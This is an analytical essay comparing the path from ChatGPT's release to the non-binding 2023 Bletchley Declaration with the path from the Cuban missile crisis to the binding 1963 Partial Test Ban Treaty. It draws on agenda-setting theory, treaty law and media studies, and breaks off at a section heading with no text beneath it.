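# ChatGPT's release and the international AI declarations of 2023, compared with the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban treaty

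## What focusing events, declarations and binding agreements are

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, to the public. On 1 November 2023, 336 days later, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of advanced AI that places no legal duty on them. The Cuban missile crisis, in which Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, ended on 28 October 1962. On 5 August 1963, 281 days later, those two countries and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. By October 1963 the treaty was in force and legally bound all three.

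In both cases, governments agreed on a text less than a year after the event that alarmed them, but only the nuclear powers' text was legally binding. Explaining this difference requires ideas from political science about how sudden events push a problem onto governments' agendas, and from international law about when an agreed text creates duties between states.

### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a book on how issues reach the agenda of the US Congress. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, recounts that Kingdon applied the term loosely to crises, disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and the personal experiences of policymakers. One of Kingdon's symbols was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. Birkland proposes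 to limit the term to crises and disasters, because only these happen at a time and place that a researcher can identify.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event dates from 1997. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) call the study behind it the gold standard in their field. Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm could come later. The harm affects, or could affect, a definable area or a "community of interest", a group that shares something other than location. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

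The definition includes harm that has not yet happened, so a near miss can qualify, such as a nuclear crisis that ends without nuclear war. Simultaneous discovery matters because it removes the head start that officials and industries usually have in deciding how to present a problem. Suddenness has a similar effect. DeLeo and colleagues report that an event's suddenness, together with claims that nobody could have foreseen it, consistently adds to its influence.

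The definition is also narrower than everyday use of the term. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19, which commentators and scholars widely called a focusing event, did not meet several of Birkland's criteria. Experts had expected something like it, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one place. The pandemic still had a profound effect on what Congress and the American media discussed, so an event can draw a government's attention without meeting the definition. This matters for ChatGPT because Birkland treats technological change as something that may look sudden but tends to build up over time.

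Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know how focal an event was until its effects have appeared. In his own work, he looked for those effects over the two years after an event. This caution avoids a circular argument, since an event that counts as focusing only because a treaty followed cannot explain the treaty.

### Policy windows

Kingdon's larger theory describes what has to be in place when a focusing event occurs. It grew out of the "garbage can" model of 1972. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and decision opportunities exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon simplified the model to three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that people think government should address, which come to attention through statistics, feedback on existing programmes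 and focusing events. The policy stream holds proposals. The politics stream consists of who is in office, what organised interests want and what politicians think the national mood is.

A policy window is the short period in which a problem has attention, a proposal is ready to meet it, and leaders are willing to act. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who try to attach a favoured proposal to the current problem before the window closes. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has had time to work out options from scratch, so solutions may need to exist beforehand. A fast agreement after a shock may therefore owe much to drafting done years earlier.

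The theory predicts with some confidence that focusing events will draw attention. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. The theory does not predict that any decision will follow. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone uses them. Hemesath (2025), restating the theory in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, claims only that policy change becomes more likely when a skilled entrepreneur joins the streams in an open window.

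Focusing events in the United States have had very different effects on policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw enormous attention but seldom lead to policy change. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to deep conflict, in which rival groups flood the debate with their own versions of the problem and crowd each other out. Even a new law may change little, since many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes. Birkland adds that an obvious tactic for opponents of change is to delay until alarm gives way to talk of costs.

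Kingdon built this account from interviews with people in US health care and transport policy, so it describes events inside one government. Applying it to diplomacy means adding that each government needs its own window, that these windows must be open at the same time, and that every government must be able to accept the proposal. This becomes harder as more governments have to agree, unless the text requires little of them.

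### What makes an agreement binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules on treaties and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The Convention came six years after the test ban treaty, but most of its rules were ones that states already followed as custom.

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to signal that they are stating aspirations and not taking on obligations, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty. In the Bletchley Declaration, as in the Rio Declaration, governments jointly state what they believe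 or intend without taking on obligations.

Whether a document is a binding agreement depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations. The UN's main court, the International Court of Justice, applied this test to a boundary dispute in *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025). Gabon relied on a "Convention" of 1974, which the judges assumed, without deciding, that the two presidents had signed. The judges found that it was not a treaty, by 14 votes to 1 according to the court's *The Court delivers its Judgment on the merits* (2025), even though it had a preamble, ten articles, a clause on entry into force and verbs such as "cede" and "recognize", and the UN had registered it in 2004. They considered the text, the circumstances of its drafting and what the parties did afterwards, and gave the most weight to the last of these.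 Neither state had ever carried the document out, and neither had invoked it when they negotiated over the same islands and borders between 1979 and 2003.

Governments can make their intention plainer by stating it in the text. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented the first five draft conclusions on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee. Under the draft, a clause saying that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to establish the intention, though other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh all the indications together.

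Even in a treaty, whether a provision creates a legal duty depends on its wording. Bodansky, in *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, written before the 2015 Paris climate conference, gives the example of the UN climate convention, which is a treaty. One article lists things that the parties "shall" do. Another says that industrialised countries would "aim" to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which does not oblige them to reach that level. Drafters can also weaken "shall" with the words that follow it. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a report for the legal committee of the Organization of American States, gives the example of "shall work towards", and warns that no particular words make a text a treaty.

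A state usually joins a major treaty in stages, starting with signature. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for that or the negotiators agreed on it, but treaties on grave matters normally also require ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. In those cases, signature authenticates the text and shows a willingness to continue the process, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A signatory must also act in good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Under the Vienna Convention, this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. If the state ratifies, the duty continues until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed.

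Domestic politics can block ratification. The US president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify what American law calls a treaty, and Bodansky cites the impossibility of getting that consent as one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

The last stage is entry into force, which happens on the date the treaty sets or when its conditions are met. If the treaty sets neither, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to it. The parties must then perform it in good faith, and none may use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. The three powers were therefore not yet fully bound by the test ban when they signed it in August 1963. A declaration skips all of these stages, which is a large part of why governments can finish one at a two-day summit.

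### Binding, enforceable and domestic rules

In international law, an agreement can be binding even if nobody will punish a breach. Bodansky separates legal force from three other properties: whether a court can apply the rule, whether anyone imposes sanctions for breaking it, and how precise it is. Many international agreements, perhaps most, are binding but provide no route to a court and little enforcement. Conversely, US law allows trade sanctions against countries that undermine international conservation programmes, even if they have broken no legal rule.

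Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, is separate from whether the agreement is legally binding. A treaty can have no verification, and a non-binding text can still include some form of review. Non-binding texts can also be effective. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was explicitly non-legal, yet Bodansky counts it among the most successful human rights instruments because its regular review conferences kept attention on the Soviet bloc's record and gave campaigners there something to organise around.

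Domestic law is binding in a different way. A national statute on AI can impose heavy duties on companies and back them with fines, but it creates no obligation towards another state, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it without consulting anyone abroad. As Fife notes, an agreement with no force in international law may still have binding effects under a participant's own law. The EU's AI Act is harder to classify because it applies across a bloc of countries, but it puts no duty on the American or Chinese government. Rules of this kind, however strict, cannot replace the binding agreement that the leading AI powers lack.

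### What so few cases can show

With only two main cases, almost any difference between them can look like an explanation. For example, three governments signed the test ban, while 28 governments and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley text. Governments also owned the bombs, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. Bodansky describes the same difficulty in research on whether legal form makes agreements more effective, because a proper test would vary only the form and hold everything else constant. When he wrote, two decades of that research had produced no definitive answer, even with far more agreements to study.

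DeLeo and colleagues had enough disease outbreaks to compare COVID-19 with SARS, Ebola, avian flu and swine flu, counting mentions in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. Too few nuclear crises have ended in treaties to allow a similar comparison.

Comparing Cuba and ChatGPT also introduces selection bias, because an agreement followed each of them and the comparison leaves out the alarms that led nowhere. If Cairney and Zahariadis are right that most policy windows close unused, the omitted cases are the majority, and these two cannot show how often a shock produces an agreement of any kind. The intervals of 336 and 281 days also measure different tasks, since non-binding AI texts are quicker to adopt than binding rules, as K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) observes.

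Two cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The test ban shows that rival powers can conclude a binding arms agreement within a year of a crisis, and Bletchley shows that worldwide attention and quick diplomacy are not sufficient for a treaty. Comparing the two can also rule out some explanations, since a factor equally present both times cannot by itself account for the different results. For judging the remaining explanations, the negotiating record is a better guide than the comparison, because it can show whether officials gave a suspected reason at the time and whether the text changed when that reason came up. Other AI agreements of the same period also help, since they involve roughly the same technology but differ in their parties and legal form.

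## From the Cuban missile crisis to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1962 to 1963

The idea of a test ban was about eight years older than the Cuban missile crisis. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the yield was about 15 megatons, almost double the forecast. Fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to people on a nearby atoll. That year, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, traces the treaty back to this proposal,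 which steadily gained support among states without nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of State dates the first negotiations to May 1955, when the Soviet Union included an end to tests in its proposals to a UN disarmament subcommittee.

### What was on the table before the crisis

The main obstacle was verification. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion looked much like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a monitoring network of at least 170 control posts on land, with others on ships. They accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to find out what had happened. Talks between the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and continued almost without a break until January 1962. All three countries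 stopped testing soon after the talks began, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961.

Part of the dispute over verification rested on a mistake. In January 1959 the United States announced new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to identify than the scientists had thought, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified US documents with commentary. Soviet officials rightly challenged the numbers. US Air Force analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that the error went unnoticed for several years.

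Even so, the three governments came close to agreement in the spring of 1960. They had settled on a ban that left out small underground tests, which a moratorium would cover instead. Only the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections were left to be decided at a summit in Paris. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement there.

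Leaving underground tests out of the ban was a simpler way around the problem. In April 1959 Eisenhower had suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a ban in phases, starting with atmospheric tests. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* offered to end atmospheric tests and rely on existing means of detection. Khrushchev accepted neither offer. According to Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, one reason was that Moscow expected the Americans and British to be better at testing underground. Both sides also saw that other countries could still develop a bomb through underground tests.

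Goodby worked on the test ban at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small US body that Congress created in September 1961. In the summer of 1962 the agency drafted two treaties, a comprehensive ban with inspections and a partial ban without them. It kept the partial draft short, in line with the British view that Moscow would accept only a very simple text. The American and British delegations presented both drafts in Geneva on 27 August 1962. In the accompanying *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy and Macmillan (1962) called a guaranteed end to all tests a fundamental objective. They would also accept the partial ban, because tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water "can be effectively verified without on-site inspections" (quoted in a press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past).

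The Soviet Union immediately rejected both drafts. But at the United Nations General Assembly that autumn, one delegate noted that neither bloc still insisted on special arrangements to monitor those three environments. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already contained a workable proposal two months before the crisis.

### The crisis and the letters of that winter

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. The Harvard political scientist Allison (2022) reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that Kennedy privately put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even. The danger was greater than Washington realised, because over a hundred tactical nuclear missiles had already reached Cuba undetected by US intelligence, according to the historian Buchleiter in *Crises as Catalysts*.

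Khrushchev and Kennedy both linked the crisis to a test ban in letters they wrote during its last two days. On 27 October Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, complained that the United States had surrounded his country with bases and put missiles in Turkey, on its border. He offered to remove the missiles in Cuba if Kennedy removed those in Turkey, and urged that statesmen not let matters reach "a military catastrophe". He added that a settlement could make it easier to agree on a test ban, so that the atmosphere would "no longer be poisoned". The next day Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, wrote that events had been close to becoming "unmanageable". He wanted to give priority to the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban.

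Khrushchev returned to the subject on 19 December. He wrote that, with the Cuban crisis over, the two countries could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and he offered two or three on-site inspections a year. He thought this met the American position, because he understood that the US negotiator, Ambassador Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister that Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten (Kennedy, 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, released in January). Kennedy regarded that as a large concession, since the United States had previously insisted on twelve to twenty.

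### The dispute over inspections

The American figure was originally based on statistical sampling. Burr and Montford explain that US officials in the early 1960s usually spoke of 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later decided that eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. Kennedy believed the Senate would never have approved a treaty with two or three inspections when the United States had recently asked for 20, and Goodby agrees.

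Khrushchev saw inspections as a political concession. In a letter of 7 January 1963, he told Kennedy that he considered them unnecessary and had offered them only for the sake of agreement. The Soviet Union usually offered three, though in late 1961 it had refused any. Khrushchev also suspected that inspectors would be spies. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he gave another reason for his reluctance: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

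American, British and Soviet negotiators met in New York that January. The Soviet delegates would discuss only the number of inspections, and would not accept more than the two or three Khrushchev had offered. The Americans and British also wanted to discuss how inspections would work and where to put automatic seismic stations, since better inspections might allow for fewer of them. The talks broke up at the end of the month, and the chance for a test ban that the crisis had created three months earlier seemed to be gone. Goodby calls the talks a diplomatic disaster and writes that Khrushchev was deeply offended, probably because he thought he had made an offer in good faith.

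The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pressed Kennedy in March to try again. Goodby drafted their joint letter of 15 April. In it, Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, pointed out that the West had reduced its demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven, while the Soviets offered three. They also offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. When the two ambassadors delivered the letter on 24 April, Khrushchev spent most of the meeting complaining about the New York talks. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, concluded that Khrushchev would not move on the test ban for the time being. Khrushchev's reply of 8 May was full of further complaints, but in it he agreed to receive the envoys.

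### Kennedy's speech, the hotline and the Moscow talks

Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account from that summer, gives a practical reason for the promise. US officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon start a new series of atmospheric tests, while the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964. The promise therefore required Washington to give up little in the short run. Khrushchev still called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

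US officials expected little from the talks. At a meeting on 13 June, Averell Harriman, Kennedy's chosen envoy, suggested that if Moscow was likely to refuse, the trip should be either cancelled or used for propaganda. Others thought the main purpose of a partial ban was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but doubted that it would help.

On 20 June the American and Soviet delegates in Geneva signed the hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that took effect on signature. It provided for a telegraph line between Washington and Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The hotline carried typed messages, although Allison describes it as a telephone link.

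The crisis had shown why the two leaders needed a direct link, since, according to Allison, messages between them had taken 11 hours to arrive. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, a history of the hotline, records that the United States had proposed rapid communications between heads of government before the crisis, in April 1962, and that the Soviet Union made a similar proposal that July. Both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate its own from the rest of its plan. In December, after the crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time.

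Khrushchev changed his position on the partial ban on 2 July, when he said in a speech in East Berlin that the Soviet Union was willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to Goodby, this was the first time that Moscow had accepted such a ban without also demanding a moratorium on underground tests. Khrushchev claimed that his government had made the proposal before and that Western demands for inspections had frustrated it, but ten months earlier he had turned down a Western draft that required no inspections.

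Khrushchev received Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, in the Kremlin on 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev began by withdrawing his offer of two or three inspections. He compared Western assurances about spying to those of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. A partial ban needed no inspections, however, and he was ready to sign one. The envoys said their governments preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept a partial one. Khrushchev gave them a short Soviet draft, and Harriman handed over copies of the August 1962 text.

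Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc, but did not make the test ban depend on it. He agreed to drop a reference to France, which had its own bomb and was not at the talks. The American draft had allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, but the final text did not. Officials in Washington complained that their delegation had "pact fever", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. Goodby writes that they based it on the August 1962 draft.

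### Ratification and the treaty's terms

The three foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August. Kennedy then needed the Senate's consent, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, could have defeated the treaty there. In April they had argued that the United States could stay ahead only by testing "in all environments". They now accepted the treaty on condition that the White House met their demands on further testing and better US monitoring. After almost three weeks of floor debate, the Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy ratified it on 7 October, according to the U.S. Department of State, though Burr and Montford give the date as 5 October. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, when the three governments deposited their instruments of ratification.

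The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), the official British text, has five articles. Article I requires each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The ban covers peaceful explosions too, because telling them apart from weapons tests would have required extra controls. Parties also must not encourage or take part in such explosions elsewhere. An underground explosion breaks the treaty only if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders.

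All other underground testing remained legal and continued for three more decades, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes. The treaty also does not limit how many nuclear weapons a state may build or how it may use them. It provides for no inspections and creates no monitoring body, so each party has to rely on its own instruments to detect violations.

The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice to the others if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Amendments need the votes of a majority of the parties, and each of the three original parties has a veto. Any state may join, but France and China never signed, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

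### How much the crisis caused

The strongest evidence that the crisis helped bring about the test ban concerns Khrushchev. According to Goodby, he seemed to lose interest in a ban after the U-2 incident of 1960, and the missile crisis changed his attitude. Khrushchev's own letters support this account. In October and December 1962 he wrote that the end of the crisis was an opening for a test ban. Allison gives the crisis a larger role. He argues that Kennedy learned from it that nuclear rivals must restrain themselves, and that arms control grew out of this lesson. In the June speech, Kennedy warned against confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war".

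The timing of the treaty fits this account less well. The winter letters concerned a comprehensive ban, and the talks that followed failed. Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. The crisis may therefore explain why the two governments returned to the subject, but not why they agreed on a partial ban that summer. Earlier confrontations had also hurt the prospects for a ban. The U-2 incident ended hopes of an agreement in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. The near-agreement of 1960 also suggests that the three powers could negotiate seriously without first coming to the brink of war.

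Public fear of fallout helps to explain what the treaty covers. It bans the tests that spread the most contamination, and its preamble lists ending that contamination among the parties' aims. Harriman told Khrushchev that even a partial ban would relieve the world's fears for future generations. The Duck of Minerva essay stresses the pressure from newly independent states and from peace activists, who met in Ghana in June 1962 to call for a world without the bomb. Leaders had felt this pressure for years. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to his advisers that everyone seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But such a long-standing fear cannot by itself explain why agreement came in 1963, since the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 despite it.

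Concern about West Germany gave Moscow another reason to want a test ban. According to Burr and Montford, Soviet leaders worried that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons. They were also alarmed by an American plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO's European members would help to run. Macmillan, too, opposed a German nuclear arsenal and hoped that a test ban would help to prevent one. In Moscow, Khrushchev proposed limits on the forces stationed in East and West Germany without success, but West Germany did sign the test ban. Its signature appears in the British text among those added in London between August and October. The signature had some value to Khrushchev, though Kennedy's advisers recognised that a country could still develop a bomb through underground tests. Soviet concern about Germany was also older than the missile crisis, so it does not explain the change of July 1963 either.

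The Soviet break with China fits the date best. The quarrel was reaching its height in July 1963, and Goodby writes that Khrushchev scheduled the test ban talks to follow a meeting with a Chinese delegation in Moscow. On 18 July Harriman cabled that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was his battle with the Chinese communists, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Harriman expected Khrushchev to persuade as many countries as possible to join the treaty, so that China would be alone in refusing. But this was an American diplomat's theory about Soviet motives. When Harriman asked about China at the Kremlin meeting, Khrushchev told him to go to Peking himself. In March, Thompson had concluded that the same quarrel would leave Khrushchev too preoccupied to think seriously about a test ban.

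The documents suggest that the crisis played a limited role in the treaty. The crisis brought Khrushchev back to the negotiations, but the quarrel with China more likely explains why he accepted a partial ban that summer.

His change of mind led to a treaty so quickly because others had kept the proposal alive. Goodby argues that without Macmillan's persistence and the work of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Washington would probably have put off the test ban until a second Kennedy term. Goodby used to work for the agency and so has a stake in this conclusion, but the record supports part of it. The agency had drafted the text that Harriman took to Moscow, and Goodby had drafted the letter offering to send senior envoys there. Buchleiter, who sees the crisis as a catalyst, also credits the agency with preparing the proposals the treaty was based on.

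## How ChatGPT's release put AI on governments' agendas

The US government treated the missiles in Cuba as a threat from the day it discovered them, whereas governments first encountered ChatGPT as a popular product. Much of the alarm about AI came four to six months after ChatGPT's release, when AI researchers and the heads of AI companies warned publicly about what more capable systems might do.

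### From the release to the extinction statement

ChatGPT gained a million users within days, according to *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025). By early 2023 it had 100 million active users a month, making it the fastest-growing app in history, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Earlier AI systems each did one kind of task, such as recommending posts or playing Go, whereas ChatGPT could attempt many kinds. It was also easy to try, and government ministers, journalists and the general public were all playing with it over Christmas 2022, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for humanity*.

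Early expert advice in Britain focused on the opportunities of AI. In December 2022 the AI Council, a committee that advised the government, wrote a memo urging rapid action to build national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to the council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023).

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. The first prominent warning followed within weeks, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The letter was dated 22 March, and newspapers reported it a week later. Of the warnings that spring, it came closest to a proposal for arms control. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and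 to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

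More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed the letter in March, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The total later passed 31,000. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted three researchers from Google's AI company DeepMind, but few others from the leading labs signed. Some researchers objected that the letter directed attention to the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied with a call to focus on concrete, short-term risks, as Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues note in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024).

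Geoffrey Hinton, who had also won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google at the start of May to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He wanted scientists to make sure they could control AI before expanding it further, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

On 4 May the US vice president, Kamala Harris, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. President Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023). The White House (2023) listed three main subjects: openness about AI systems, ways to test whether they are safe and effective, and protection against attackers. Officials asked the companies to follow two existing sets of voluntary guidelines. The executives committed only to keep talking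 to the administration.

Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the risks of advanced AI justified government intervention. He also supported licensing the makers of the largest models. With two OpenAI colleagues, he proposed an international safety organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to discuss "joint action" on safe development (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023).

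Six days later all three executives signed a 22-word statement from another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed, though no leader of Meta had. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, executives from Microsoft and Google, and AI professors from Chinese universities.

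The statement contained no policy proposal. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long list of measures would have diluted the message. The organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies. Leaving out proposals also helped them attract the company heads, few of whose employees had signed the pause letter, which made specific demands. Hendrycks argued in the press release that AI needed as much effort as countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

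### How much attention rose

News coverage of AI grew steeply after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and the six months after the release by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, more than sixfold, although the study's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase may be smaller.

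The share of articles containing language about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators read 400 sentences with such language, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One thought it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other thought so for 31% and 67.5%. Fraud and other specific abuses accounted for much of the change, but the share of broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled.

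These figures cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings, because the second period ran until 31 May 2023 and includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the first reports of the extinction statement. Ryazanov and colleagues make no causal claim. Their search data are more useful here, because they show that public interest in AI surged immediately after the release, months before the pause letter. Ryazanov and colleagues put the increase at several orders of magnitude over the previous year. The data come from Google Trends, which gives only relative figures on a scale of 0 to 100, so the timing is more reliable than the size.

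Polls from these months are weaker evidence. In one, 30% of American college students said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2022, a surprisingly high figure because the product was only a month old at the end of that year. The Center for AI Safety cited another poll, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Each poll covers only one point in time, so neither shows how much opinion had changed.

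*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied speeches from 2014 to 2024 and found that discussion of AI surged after ChatGPT's release in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Software grouped the speeches by topic, and two people independently sorted the results into themes, according to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025). Discussion surged mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation, but priorities differed. American speakers emphasised defence, while those in Singapore linked AI to economic innovation and the workforce. The European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. The Swiss discussed AI less, and mostly as a matter for regulation.

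A surge in four such different legislatures is good evidence that AI had moved up official agendas, but a parliament can discuss a subject far more often without changing what it says. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the narratives about AI in them stayed largely the same after ChatGPT. Those narratives already included the belief that governments can control AI and calls for coordinated regulation, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German research institute where Goldmann works.

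In Sweden, academics led the newspaper debate. Bruinsma and colleagues searched opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 pieces mentioning AI, of which 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of those 74 and politicians 14. The number of articles rose noticeably from January 2023, and pieces about short-term risks such as bias increased the most. Only 11 of the 74 dealt mainly with long-term or existential risk, and politicians wrote none of them. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it suggests that fear of extinction did not dominate debate everywhere.

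### Whether the release was a focusing event

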